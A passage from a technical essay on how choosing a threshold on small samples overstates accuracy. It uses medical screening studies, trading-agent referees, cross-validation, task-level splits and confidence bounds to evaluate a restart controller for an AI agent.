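The accuracy of medical tests changes in this way between groups of patients. Leeflang compares dementia checklists in elderly people with memory difficulties from the general population and in people already in diagnostic care. Sensitivity was 78% in the first group and 73% in the second, and specificity fell from 88% to 71%, which lowered balanced accuracy from 0.83 to 0.72. A dipstick test for urinary tract infection had a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 78% in a group where 7% of patients had an infection, and 92% and 42% in a group where half did. Its balanced accuracy was 0.67 in both groups, although it missed a larger share of infections in the first and wrongly flagged a larger share of uninfected patients in the second. Chance may account for some of these differences, but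 the patients also differed in how ill they were and what other conditions they had.

The best threshold can differ between groups within a single dataset. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* gives the example of spinal-fluid markers for Alzheimer's disease, whose levels differ between women and men, and argues for estimating a separate cutoff for each sex. An agent's runs may vary in the same way with programming language or task length. A threshold chosen on all the archived runs together suits the mix of tasks in the archive. When users start to send more long tasks, the best threshold can move even though the agent, the judge model and the score have not changed.

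## How large the overstatement is in simulations and controlled experiments

The team cannot measure how much its figure of 0.80 overstates the truth, because nobody knows how the 0.6 threshold performs on the agent's runs in general. Researchers can measure overstatement in studies where they know the true accuracy, either because they invented the distributions that scores come from or because they treat a very large set of real records as the whole population. They draw small samples, choose a cutoff on each, and compare the cutoff's accuracy on that sample with its true accuracy.

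### Simulated test results

Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) simulated the selection of cutoffs for medical tests in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff*. They varied the total sample size from 20 to 1,000 patients, the share of patients with the disease from 5% to 95%, and the spread and shape of the test results. For each combination, they drew 2,000 samples and chose the cutoff with the highest Youden index in each sample.

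In the basic scenario, where true sensitivity and specificity are both 84%, the median estimate was about 90% with 20 patients per class and 86% with 100, or 6 and 2 points too high. Individual estimates varied far more than these medians suggest. With 20 patients per class, the middle half of the sensitivity estimates ranged from 80% to 95%, and 60% of all the estimates were above 89%. Luck explains part of that, since by a binomial calculation, a cutoff fixed in advance at its best value would give a sensitivity above 89% in about 36% of such samples. With 100 patients per class, 27% of samples still overstated sensitivity by more than 5 points, compared with about 6% for a fixed cutoff. In some of these samples, the chosen cutoff was too low, which raises sensitivity at the expense of specificity.

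Leeflang measures these errors relative to the accuracy of the best cutoff, so they correspond to the overshoot. They exclude the accuracy lost by using the chosen cutoff instead of the best one. If the large-sample ratio holds, a clinic that adopted the chosen cutoff would see balanced accuracy fall by about a third more than the overshoot.

The shape of the distributions had little effect on the average bias, but it mattered in particular cases. With one skewed distribution, 60% of samples overstated sensitivity by more than 5 percentage points, compared with only 35% for another distribution of the same family. The bias is also smaller for nearly perfect tests, because sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. As a rule of thumb, Leeflang suggests having at least 100 people with the disease and 100 without before estimating a cutoff from the data, while the team has 20 of each.

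The same study looked for the bias in published research, using five systematic reviews that included both studies with cutoffs fixed beforehand and studies that chose cutoffs from their own data. The diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among the ill divided by the odds among the healthy, was 1.71 times as high in the studies that chose cutoffs from their data (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.82). For a test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 84%, that is equivalent to reporting about 87% for both. The difference is in the same direction as in the simulations and of a similar size, but it is weaker evidence because the two groups of studies may differ in other ways and the interval only just excludes no difference.

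### Smoother ways of choosing a cutoff

A sweep fits the irregularities in the observed data, so an obvious remedy is to smooth the data first. Leeflang tested several ways of doing this on samples of 40 people, half with the disease.

Fitting a normal distribution to each class worked well when the scores were normal, with a median of 85% against a true 84%. When the scores were skewed, it underestimated sensitivity by 2 to 13 points and overestimated specificity by 7 or 8 points. Its error averaged 5.9 points across all five scenarios and both rates, no better than the plain sweep. Leeflang does not recommend it for general use.

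Fitting gamma distributions, which can take many skewed shapes, brought the average error down to 2.0 points, but some scenarios used gamma distributions to generate the data, which favoured this method. Drawing a smooth curve through the observed ROC points gave an average error of 2.3 points without assuming any distribution. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which chooses the cutoff on all patients but one and then classifies that one, gave an average error of 2.9 points. This method put specificity 1 to 5 points too low, and the researchers had no explanation for this.

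*cutpointr* (2020) describes a software package that offers several such methods, including one that averages the best cutoffs from many bootstrap samples. The averaging method requires no smoothing parameter or assumption about the distributions, and it works for any performance measure. *A novel nonparametric approach for estimating cut-offs in continuous risk indicators* notes that the established methods assume that scores are normal or can be transformed to be normal, or else depend on a smoothing parameter.

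Even a good model leaves some bias, although it was small in one set of simulations by Yuan and colleagues. Their model-based estimator overstated the Youden index by 4.3% of its true value with 50 people per class, 1.7% with 100 and 0.7% with 200. But smoothing mainly corrects the average overstatement, and the cutoff and accuracy estimated from a single small study remain uncertain. Leeflang therefore advises researchers with small samples to plot all the results and a smoothed ROC curve rather than pick out the point with the highest Youden index.

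### Resampling a depression questionnaire

Invented distributions may be tidier than real ones. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, used real answers instead. The PHQ-9 is a nine-question screening form on which higher scores suggest depression. The researchers pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression according to a diagnostic interview, and treated this pool as the whole population. The best cutoff in it was a score of 8 or more, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. (The usual clinical cutoff is 10. The researchers pooled different kinds of interview and ignored sampling weights to keep the experiment simple, so they do not recommend 8 for practice.)

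They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and chose the cutoff with the highest Youden index in each sample. The table gives the average error in percentage points, relative to the true accuracy of a cutoff of 8. The last column averages the two before it.

| Participants per sample | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 | +3.5 |
| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +2.3 |
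| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

The errors in balanced accuracy shrink at close to the theoretical rate of n^(−2/3). At that rate, the error of 3.5 points at 100 participants would fall to 2.2, 1.2 and 0.8 points in the larger samples.

Levis and colleagues also applied a fixed cutoff of 8 to every sample. The average error in sensitivity was −0.8 points with 100 participants and within 0.2 points of zero at the larger sizes, and the average error in specificity was never more than 0.1 points. The population and the questionnaire were the same, so the choice of cutoff must have caused the bias. Even in samples where the sweep selected 8, the correct cutoff, sensitivity was still too high on average, because 8 is more likely to be selected in samples where it performs better than usual.

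The chosen cutoffs ranged from 2 to 21 in samples of 100 participants, and only 17% of these samples gave a cutoff of 8. In samples of 1,000, the cutoffs ranged from 5 to 11, and 33% of samples gave 8. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools*, found a similar pattern for a questionnaire on depression around childbirth. Its cutoffs ranged from 5 to 17 with 100 participants and from 8 to 13 with 1,000, while the overstatement of sensitivity fell from 7 percentage points to 1.

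Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, with a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression. In 76% of them, the best cutoff differed from the standard one, and the researchers in 40% of those studies recommended their own cutoff for their population. Yet the best cutoff varies just as much by chance between samples from a single population. A team that finds a best threshold of 0.5 for Python tasks and 0.7 for Java tasks should suspect chance before concluding that the two languages need different controllers.

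A cutoff can be unstable without performing badly in the sample used to choose it. In *Beyond Modified Transudates*, a study of a blood-analyser index for a viral disease in cats, the researchers used a sweep to select a cutoff of 6.30. Their prespecified cutoff of 7.54 had the same sensitivity and specificity in those animals. When they resampled their data 3,000 times, the middle 95% of the selected cutoffs ranged from 3.62 to 17.42.

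Simulation and resampling can measure the bias this accurately because every sample comes from one known population. For the same reason, they can't show whether a clinic's next patients will resemble those in the study, or whether a team's runs next month will resemble its archive. Any such change can raise or lower accuracy, and its effect is separate from the errors in the table.

### Why sensitivity took most of the bias

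About 10% of the people in the pool had depression, so a sample of 100 contains roughly 10 cases and 90 non-cases. Moving one case across the cutoff changes sensitivity by 10 percentage points, while moving one non-case changes specificity by only 1.1. Sensitivity therefore varies much more by chance, and choosing the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity mostly favors cutoffs where sensitivity happens to be high in that sample. Levis and colleagues give this explanation and add that the scores were also distributed differently, with non-cases bunched at low scores and cases spread out.

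Large-sample theory gives a rough rule for how the overshoot in J divides between sensitivity and specificity. The two classes have equal densities at the best cutoff, so the noise each class contributes nearby is inversely proportional to the size of that class. If the chosen cutoffs are not too high or too low on average, sensitivity's share of the overshoot equals the share of non-cases in the sample, which is 90% when 10% are cases. In the samples of 100, sensitivity accounted for 6.4 of the 7.0 points, or 91%. In the larger samples it accounted for all of the overshoot, and specificity was very slightly understated.

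Leeflang's simulations also show more bias in the measure estimated from the smaller group, but the difference is less extreme. When 10% of patients had the disease, the median bias was 5.9 points for sensitivity and 3.6 for specificity. When 90% had it, the median bias was 2.2 points for sensitivity and 6.7 for specificity. The two studies need not conflict, because medians and averages can differ substantially when the estimates are skewed. Many simulations would miss this effect because they use classes of equal size. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* lists equal class sizes as a limitation of its design, which followed earlier studies.

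For a controller, the overshoot depends more on the size of the smaller class than on the total number of runs. Suppose a team has 1,000 recorded runs but only 20 failures, and the scores follow the two normal distributions used earlier. The large-sample formula gives an overshoot of about 3.4 points of balanced accuracy. Nearly all of it comes from sensitivity, which would look almost 7 points too high. With only 200 runs, half of them failures, the overshoot would be 1.8 points.

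### Trading agents and leaky referees

A sweep searches over one score, whereas an agent can keep proposing new candidates for years. In *Propose, Don't Judge*, Qu, Chen and Wang (2026) studied this with agents that look for investment factors, which rank shares by a characteristic such as recent volatility in the hope of predicting returns. A proposer submits factors, and a referee decides which ones to admit to a portfolio. Like candidate thresholds, the factors have already been picked out and still need a test on later data.

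The researchers combined three proposers with four referees. The proposers were a script that cycled through types of factor, an algorithm that favoured types with recent successes, and a language model. One referee was valid, and the researchers froze its rules so that no proposer could change them. This referee gives every factor an imaginary capital of 1 and each day bets part of it that the factor's ranking will match that day's returns. It uses only days after the factor was submitted. The capital of a worthless factor has no tendency to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. Because many factors compete, the actual threshold is much higher, at 40,000 for the first admission.

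Each of the other referees breaks one rule:

- The peeking referee runs an ordinary t-test every day from the 60th day on, and admits a factor the first time the p-value is 0.05 or less.
- The relaxing referee also uses bets, but lowers the bar as a factor gets older.
- The referee with no gate admits every factor after 126 trading days.

In a synthetic market, the researchers knew which factors were true because they had planted them. On ten years of Chinese share prices they could not know this, so they counted a factor as false if its average daily rank correlation with returns after submission was below 0.015. The right-hand column shows how many more true factors per 100 proposals the language model found than the script did, counting only factors still in use at the end.

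| Referee | Synthetic market: false admissions per 100 proposals | Real prices: false admissions per campaign, script / language model | Real prices: language model's lead over the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0 | 11.7 / 11.7 | 7 |
| Peeking | 30 to 32 | 86.2 / 37.4 | 14 |
| Relaxing | 26 to 27 | 105.2 / 43.5 | 9 |
| No gate | 84 to 85 | 196.0 / 78.0 | 22 |

In the synthetic market, the peeking referee let in at least 30% of the worthless factors, although its test has a nominal error rate of 5%. It scored each factor only on days after the factor was submitted, so using fresh data did not prevent daily checking from raising the error rate.

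The leaks produced hardly any apparent skill in the synthetic market. Under each referee, the language model and the script differed by less than one true factor per 100 proposals. But a dishonest proposer could gain a little by resubmitting rejected factors under new names. It got 2.7 more false factors per 100 proposals past the peeking referee and 0.9 more past the relaxing one, but none past the frozen one.

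On real prices, the language model's lead was twice as large under peeking as under the frozen referee, and three times as large with no gate. The extra factors met the researchers' standard, so the lead is real. Qu and colleagues attribute the larger lead to the model's own judgement, which replaces part of the missing referee. But these figures come from one language model, and with no gate two others reduced false admissions much less, to 127 and 169. The models may also have learned about these years of prices in training, an advantage they would not have in live trading.

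The frozen referee's original count somewhat understated its false admissions, because the period used to label a factor true or false included the days on which the referee had decided to admit it. When Qu and colleagues judged each factor only on the days after its admission, the frozen referee's false admissions under the script rose from 11.7 to 17.6 per campaign, while those of the leaky referees barely changed. The frozen referee had made 7 to 17 times fewer false admissions than the leaky ones, and now made 5 to 11 times fewer. When they used the level at which each type of factor covers its own trading costs, this advantage fell further, to between two and three times.

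A much simpler procedure tests each factor once, 500 trading days after submission, and corrects for the number of factors tested. When the script proposed four types of factor, this procedure admitted 16.4 false factors per campaign, close to the frozen referee's 11.7. When the script proposed nine types, which included many factors with small positive effects below the 0.015 standard, the procedure admitted 41.4, compared with the referee's 9.8.

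The frozen referee's strict testing also delayed the admission of true factors by about 500 trading days, and the resulting portfolio earned less for its risk than one that admitted everything. This was partly because the market changed during the delay. With nine types of factor, almost all of the holding periods for admitted factors fell mainly after the start of 2020, when factors based on value, quality and growth had lost their edge. The portfolio earned nothing from those three types.

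## What held-out data can establish about a frozen threshold

The easiest way to avoid an optimistic accuracy estimate is to keep some of the recorded runs out of the sweep. The team splits its 40 runs into two halves, each with 10 failures and 10 successes. It sweeps the thresholds on one half, records the best one and applies it to the other half. The outcomes in the second half had no influence on the choice, so the balanced accuracy there is an unbiased estimate of how that threshold performs on runs of the same kind.

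Splitting the runs in half leaves only 10 per class for choosing the threshold, so the chosen threshold will usually lie further from the best one than if all 40 runs were used. The test is also imprecise. If true sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, so chance alone could put it anywhere from 0.62 to 0.98. Narrowing that margin to 5 points either way would take about 120 failures and 120 successes in the test half alone.

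### Nested cross-validation

Cross-validation makes fuller use of a small archive because it uses every run for both selection and testing, though never in the same round. The team divides its runs into five folds of 4 failures and 4 successes. It sets one fold aside, sweeps thresholds on the other 32 runs, and applies the best one to the 8 it set aside. After doing this for each fold, it adds up the five confusion tables and computes one balanced accuracy from the total.

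The team has to choose the threshold afresh for every fold. If it instead added up each fixed threshold's results across the folds and picked the best total, it would reproduce its original table, because a fixed threshold treats a run the same way whichever fold the run is in. The best threshold would again be 0.6 at 0.80, and that figure would be as optimistic as before.

Suppose one fold contains both successful runs that peaked at 0.5, two more successes that peaked at 0.2 and 0.3, and failures that peaked at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. On the remaining 32 runs, a threshold of 0.5 beats 0.6 by 0.781 to 0.750, because the two runs that made 0.6 score higher in the sweep are missing. A threshold of 0.6 would have got all eight runs in the fold right, but the team applies 0.5 and wrongly interrupts those two, the kind of error that lowers the estimate.

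Leaving out one run at a time would not reveal the problem here. Whichever run the team removes, 0.6 still wins the sweep, so the estimate stays at 0.80. Leave-one-out is roughly right on average over many samples, because in some of them removing a single run changes the winner, but a team with one sample can't rely on that average.

The team needs a second, inner loop if it also learns the score from data, for instance by training a classifier on several signals. A classifier separates the runs it was trained on better than it separates new ones, so a threshold chosen on its training scores would be wrong for new runs. Within each set of 32 runs, the team therefore trains the classifier on some, scores the rest, and rotates until every run has a score from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. It chooses the threshold on those scores, retrains the classifier on all 32 runs, and then applies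 both to the 8 runs outside the set.

The cross-validation result describes the procedure of sweeping thresholds over about 32 runs of this kind and choosing the best-performing one. It is not an estimate for 0.6 specifically, because the sweeps in the five folds may well yield three different thresholds, and the team deploys the threshold from a sixth sweep over all 40 runs.

### Splitting by task

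All of this assumes the test runs are independent of the selection runs. Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent, and splitting the archive at random by run puts attempts at the same tasks in both sets.

When runs of the same task appear in both halves of the data, the test can repeat a result that won't hold on new tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks four times each, always failing ten and always solving the other ten. The controller's score is the length of the task description, which is unrelated to failure. The team puts two runs of every task in each half and sweeps thresholds on the first half, whose 40 runs cover only 20 distinct tasks. With ten tasks per class, the best threshold on an uninformative score reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.62 on average. The test half has the same tasks, lengths and outcomes, so it gives exactly the same figure as the sweep. On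 new tasks, the controller's balanced accuracy would be 0.5. If the team had kept all four runs of each task in the same half, the test would also have averaged 0.5.

Real tasks are less uniform, so the leak is usually smaller, but with five runs per task and a random half-and-half split, 94% of the test runs still have at least one other run of the same task in the selection half. Text datasets can leak in the same way. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of AI-written text partly on a collection that holds 13,371 human articles in a dozen variants, most of them altered to fool detectors. When they reversed the changes to spacing and look-alike characters in a sample, 35.4% of the rows were duplicates. A random split by row would leave versions of almost every article on both sides.

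The remedy is to hold out whole tasks, as Jain and Vedam did one task at a time for their restart rule. The team should then also calculate its margin of error from the number of tasks instead of the number of runs. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* shows how much this can widen the margin. In one of its archives, the researchers had 4,049 measurement episodes from 105 groups of related experiments, and they assigned whole groups to four separate sets. The last set had 860 episodes but only 21 groups. The rule's average net value there was 0.043 on a scale about four units wide, and the one-sided margin of error for 21 groups was 1.07. The margin would have been 0.17 for 860 independent episodes.

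Splitting by task removes only what the runs of a task have in common. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) used a public collection of children's chest X-rays that comes with a training pool and a separate test set. They trained a classifier to detect pneumonia from file properties alone, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 in cross-validation within the training pool and 0.496 on the official test set. The images for the two diagnoses had evidently been processed differently in the pool, and no way of dividing the pool could have exposed that.

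### Choosing from a declared list

The best argument for doing without new runs is that a team can choose a threshold and validate it with the same data. The team lists a finite set of settings before it looks at the outcomes. It then computes an error bound for each setting, making the bounds conservative enough that all of them hold together. The team chooses a setting only after this step, so the bound holds for whichever one it picks.

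For a single threshold fixed in advance, and n independent runs in each class, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of observing a balanced accuracy more than ε above the true value is at most exp(−4nε²). For a list of m settings, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most m times as large. Setting that to 5% gives

ε = √(ln(20m) / (4n)).

The table shows this margin in points of balanced accuracy.

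| Runs per class | One frozen setting | List of 9 | List of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 25 | 31 |
| 100 | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

If the team had declared its nine thresholds beforehand, it could claim a balanced accuracy of at least 0.55 for the threshold of 0.6. That guarantee is weak, but better than the 0.47 given by the bound that covers every possible threshold at once. With a hundred thresholds on one score, declaring them beforehand has nearly no advantage over that bound. Declaring a list helps most when the list is short, or when its settings also differ in prompts or window lengths.

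Exact binomial bounds are tighter when errors are rare. Suppose the team wants to be 95% sure that its controller interrupts fewer than 10% of successful runs. With one frozen threshold, it needs 29 successful runs with no interruptions, because 0.9²⁹ is just below 0.05. The number of runs needed grows slowly with the number of candidate thresholds, to 50 for nine candidates and 73 for a hundred.

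In *CP-AGENT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the method to an agent that solves programming-contest problems and must decide after each attempt whether to submit its program. The agent submits when a risk score is at or below a threshold, and a submission counts as an error if it fails the contest's hidden tests. For each threshold on the list, they count the submissions and failures on a set of calibration problems and compute an upper bound on the failure rate. They divide the permitted chance of a wrong bound by the number of thresholds and the number of attempts, then choose the most permissive threshold whose bound is low enough. They extend the argument to whole controllers, including their prompts, tools and stored examples. In their experiments, the list had five controllers with one threshold each, so the correction covered a choice between designs rather than a sweep over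 thresholds. Some of the individual bounds were allowed only a 0.0005 chance of being wrong.

The proof requires the calibration problems and the future problems to be independent draws from the same distribution, though attempts at the same problem may depend on each other. The same condition calls for splitting by task. The bound doesn't cover a new version of the agent or a new kind of problem. Wang and colleagues could meet the condition by drawing both sets from one benchmark. A team whose tasks arrive from users over several months has to argue that its tasks meet the condition, and a larger archive doesn't make that easier to show.

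### Separate sets for tuning, locking and validation

A more cautious design uses separate data to tune, check and validate a threshold. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* describes a simulation in which the researchers tuned a threshold on cases with nothing to find, fixed it, and tried it once on a separate set, called the lock, before running it on new validation cases. Trying the threshold on the lock can reveal that it avoids false activations only on the tuning data, before anyone uses the validation set.

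The rule never activated in the 400 validation cases with nothing to find. If the true false-activation rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.005 gives the upper bound at 99.5% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.005^(1/n).

With 400 cases, p is 1.3%, well below the 5% limit the researchers had set. A few hundred clean cases can therefore answer a question about false alarms, provided they resemble future cases.

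The validation set also included 500 cases in which extra measurement was worthwhile, to test whether the rule activates when it should. It activated in 342 of them, a sensitivity of 68.4% (95% interval 64.1% to 72.5%). With no false activations, its balanced accuracy was 0.84. The researchers then tried lower thresholds on the same data. With these, the rule activated in more of the worthwhile cases, but the most permissive threshold exceeded the 5% limit. They report these results as descriptive because the held-out result applies only to the frozen threshold.

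In an archive of cancer-cell responses to drugs, the same researchers froze a threshold of 0.5 on a different score and again found no false activations, this time in 244 groups of cell lines. But the score never reached the threshold, so the rule also missed all seven groups in which it should have acted. Its balanced accuracy was 0.5, the same as that of a controller that never acts, yet it would have passed a test that limits only false activations.

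A third archive, of microscope images of cells treated with different compounds, produced a narrower failure. The researchers chose a rule for ordering extra images on 13,748 compounds, froze it, and applied it to 11,265 others. It met six of seven criteria. The seventh required 95% confidence that no more than 35% of the extra imaging would be unnecessary. The observed share was 34.6%, but its upper confidence bound was 38.0%, so the researchers kept the existing imaging plan.

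### What frozen thresholds lose on other data

Three studies from 2026 tested a threshold that maximised balanced accuracy on one dataset, unchanged, on another. Each compared this frozen threshold with the best threshold for the new data, found by a sweep on that data. The comparison slightly favours the best threshold, because it was chosen and scored on the same data, which biases its score upward.

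*FREA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests programs that judge whether a proposed chemical reaction is feasible. One program, a version of the language model BARTSmiles, scores a reaction by how probable the stated product is, given the ingredients. The researchers set its threshold on 10,000 held-out pairs, each matching a recorded reaction with a computer-generated alternative presumed infeasible. They then applied the threshold to 751 reactions from four sources, all labelled by two chemists. The last column gives a rough calculation of the loss that would appear for each source even if the frozen threshold were ideal for it. The calculation applies the large-sample formula for overshoot to two normal distributions, whose separation is inferred from how well the score ranks that source's reactions.

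| Source of the reactions | Feasible / infeasible | Feasible accepted | Infeasible rejected | Measured loss (points) | Loss expected from optimism alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals from planning models | 197 / 85 | 63% | 80% | 1.8 | about 2 |
| Experiments that yielded nothing | 79 / 14 | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | about 6 |
| Recorded reactions edited by language models | 32 / 55 | 28% | 93% | 7.3 | about 6 |
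| Computer-generated reactions | 33 / 256 | 18% | 89% | 15.0 | about 4 |

The losses of 1.8 and 1.9 points are therefore no evidence of a bad threshold, and much of the 7.3-point loss could be an artefact of sweeping a small sample. The 15.0-point loss is too large for the same explanation. The errors in both of the lower rows are also lopsided, because the threshold rejects most of the feasible reactions.

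Class mix explains this only through the make-up of the feasible class. The share of feasible reactions also varies, from 11% to 85% across the sources, but balanced accuracy weights the classes equally, so a change in that share alone would not move the best threshold. In the tuning data, every feasible reaction was one that chemists had recorded. In the lower two rows, most feasible reactions depart from recorded ones, and a model trained to reproduce recorded reactions probably assigns them lower likelihoods. An agent's archive could mislead in the same way if nearly all its successes were short tasks and users then began sending long ones.

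In the X-ray study, Vangala and colleagues chose thresholds for nine image classifiers on 770 validation images from the training pool, keeping all images of each patient on the same side of the split. On the official test set of 618 images, these thresholds gave an average balanced accuracy of 0.787, against 0.870 for thresholds tuned on the test set itself. Chance cannot explain this loss of 8.3 points, because with that many images, the optimism from tuning on the test set accounts for about one point. The chosen thresholds still beat the default of 0.5 for all nine classifiers, by 9.0 points on average.

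Vangala and colleagues measured the shift by training another classifier to tell whether an image came from the training pool or the test set. If the two were alike, it would rank a random pair correctly half the time. It ranked 70% of pairs correctly overall, 66% for images with pneumonia and 90% for normal images. The thresholds also failed on normal images. One of the better classifiers caught 99.6% of pneumonia cases but cleared only 62.6% of healthy children. It therefore flagged about 76% of all images, although only 62.5% showed pneumonia.

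To correct that mismatch, the researchers moved the threshold until the share of flagged images matched an assumed share of pneumonia cases, which requires no labels from the test set. Balanced accuracy rose to 0.863, recovering 92% of the loss. They present this as a check on the cause, not as a rule for deployment, because it requires a reliable estimate of how common the disease is. The restart team could use the same method, adjusting the threshold until the alarm sounds on half of all runs, the share that failed in the archive. But after an update that makes the agent fail less often, this would interrupt many runs that were going well.

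In the detector study, Mady and colleagues compared frozen and retuned thresholds for six versions of their detector on four benchmarks. On three of these, the loss from freezing was always below one point. On the fourth, where the texts had been reworded without changing their meaning, it averaged 4.15 points and reached 13.58 in the worst case. All four benchmarks are held-out parts of datasets that also supplied training data, so the small losses are little evidence of how a frozen threshold would perform on text from other sources.

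Mady and colleagues concluded that the shape of the balanced-accuracy curve did not explain their losses. A misplaced threshold should lower balanced accuracy only slightly where the curve is nearly flat, and the benchmark with large losses did have a sharp peak for every version of the detector, while two of the others had broad plateaus. To test whether shape mattered, they measured how wide a range of thresholds kept balanced accuracy within one point of its maximum. Over all 24 combinations, a wider range was only weakly associated with a smaller loss (correlation −0.35). Within the separate benchmarks, the correlations were −0.19, 0.48, 0.52 and −0.90.

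With six points per benchmark, those correlations are too noisy to rule out a modest effect. But a loss requires both a curve that falls away from its peak and a threshold some distance from that peak. Held-out data from the archive show the curve, but not how far the best threshold will move when the cases change. The X-ray and chemistry studies suggest that this distance is what differs most between settings.

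### How many times the test set counts

A test set gives an unbiased estimate for a single threshold fixed in advance. If the team tries 0.6 on its test runs, dislikes the result, tries 0.5 and reports the better of the two, it has run a sweep with two thresholds, and the reported result is no longer unbiased. The margins in the table for declared lists then apply, provided the team counts every setting it tried, including those it abandoned.

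Choosing the best of several systems by their test scores can overstate the winner's performance, even when the test labels are hidden. Mady and colleagues submitted eight configurations to a public leaderboard with secret labels and presented the best one as their system. At a threshold that flags 1% of human texts, it caught 96.6% of AI texts, against 94.7% for the next best. The test has 672,000 texts, so sampling error is small. But repeated training runs of a single configuration had differed by up to 10.7 points on this measure, so the winner may owe its lead to a lucky training run.

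Relaxing the pass mark has the same effect as changing the threshold. For the archive with 105 groups, the biological-screen study's original criterion was 95% confidence that at most 35% of the extra measurements were unnecessary. No threshold met it on the calibration set, so the study instead allowed an observed share of up to 45%. After the next held-out set, it also dropped the requirement of 95% confidence that the rule's benefit justified the extra measurements, and required only a positive average net benefit. The study reports that these changes made both sets development data and that only the last set tested the complete rule. The rule passed there by ordering the extra measurement in all 860 episodes, so the result is no evidence that it can identify which measurements are useful.

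Suppose the restart team freezes the threshold at 0.6, applies it once to 100 failures and 100 successes, each from a different held-out task, and finds a balanced accuracy of 0.75. With one frozen setting, the margin is 9 points, so the team can claim with 95% confidence that the alarm's balanced accuracy is at least 0.66 on tasks like those in the archive, for the agent and judge model that produced the archive. If 0.5 does better on the same 200 runs, the claim for 0.6 still holds, and 0.5 becomes a new candidate that needs its own test set. If the developers have replaced the agent since the archive closed, the 0.66 bound applies only to the old agent.

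## What recorded runs can show about a controller that intervenes

A held-out test could confirm that the restart alarm has a balanced accuracy of 0.80 without showing whether switching the controller on makes more runs succeed. The alarm identifies runs that are likely to fail if they continue, but a restart helps only when the new attempt succeeds, and the alarm's accuracy does not measure how often that happens.

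### From alarms to outcomes

Jain and Vedam work out the effect of a restart for one task and one moment of decision, counting only the attempts that are still unfinished at that moment. They use four quantities:

- q is the chance that an attempt succeeds if it continues.
- p is the chance that a restarted attempt succeeds within the remaining budget.
- τ is the alarm's true-positive rate.
- φ is its false-positive rate.

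A restart changes the result in two cases. A share 1 − q of the attempts would fail. The alarm sounds on τ of these and p of the restarts succeed, which adds (1 − q)·τ·p to the success rate. A share q would succeed. The alarm sounds on φ of these and 1 − p of the restarts fail, which removes q·φ·(1 − p). The gain is therefore

G = (1 − q)·τ·p − q·φ·(1 − p).

With q = 0.5, τ = 0.9 and φ = 0.1, the alarm has a balanced accuracy of 90% and G = 0.5p − 0.05. If restarts never succeed, the controller lowers the success rate by 5 points. At p = 0.1 it breaks even, and at p = 0.8 it adds 35 points. (A restart can have better odds than continuing, because q leaves out the attempts that finished early.)

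Restarting every unfinished attempt, without any alarm, changes the success rate by p − q, which is 30 points here, so the alarm contributes only 5 points of the 35-point gain. A perfect alarm would contribute only 10 points beyond restarting every unfinished attempt. At p = 0.5, restarting them all leaves the success rate unchanged, and the same alarm adds 20 points.

The controller does more good than harm when

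p > q·φ / ((1 − q)·τ + q·φ).

The right-hand side is the share of flagged attempts that would have succeeded anyway. At the team's threshold of 0.6, where τ = 0.8 and φ = 0.2, it is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so at least one restart in five has to succeed.

The formula assumes that the restart returns the task to its initial state, that the alarm uses none of the budget, and that, for a given task, the new attempt's outcome is independent of both the alarm and how the old attempt would have ended. The third assumption usually fails when a team pools different tasks. If an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half, q and p are both 0.5 across all tasks, and the formula gives a gain of 20 points for an alarm with τ = 0.9 and φ = 0.1. The true gain is zero, because each restart ends the same way the original attempt would have. Jain and Vedam therefore estimate p and q separately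 for each task before averaging.

They also give a form that needs no independence:

G = E[A·(Y_R − Y_C)].

Here E is the average over attempts, and A is 1 if the alarm sounds and 0 otherwise. Y_R is the outcome after the intervention and Y_C is the outcome of continuing, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. This covers restarts that keep the agent's edits, where the old attempt influences the new one. But no single attempt can show both Y_R and Y_C.

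### Error costs and the choice of threshold

Balanced accuracy rises with the Youden index, J = τ − φ. The gain G weights τ by (1 − q)·p and φ by q·(1 − p), and these weights are equal only when p = q. Then G = q·(1 − q)·J, so the threshold that maximises balanced accuracy also maximises the gain, whatever the score. The sweep is therefore certain to pick the best threshold for restarts only if a new attempt is exactly as likely to succeed as the old one.

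When p and q differ, another threshold may do better. The table shows G, in percentage points, for some of the team's thresholds. The values assume that the 40 runs are attempts at one task, that the decision comes at the same point in each run, and that the sensitivities and specificities from the sweep are accurate.

| Threshold | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −9.0 | 11.3 | 24.8 |
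| 0.5 | −3.5 | 13.8 | **25.3** |
| 0.6 | 0.0 | **15.0** | 25.0 |
| 0.7 | **2.0** | 12.5 | 19.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 11.5 |

The threshold of 0.6 remains the best choice for any p between one third and two thirds. It should be higher if p is below that range, because a false alarm then does more harm than was assumed in the sweep. It should be lower if p is above the range, though the difference is tiny at p = 0.7.

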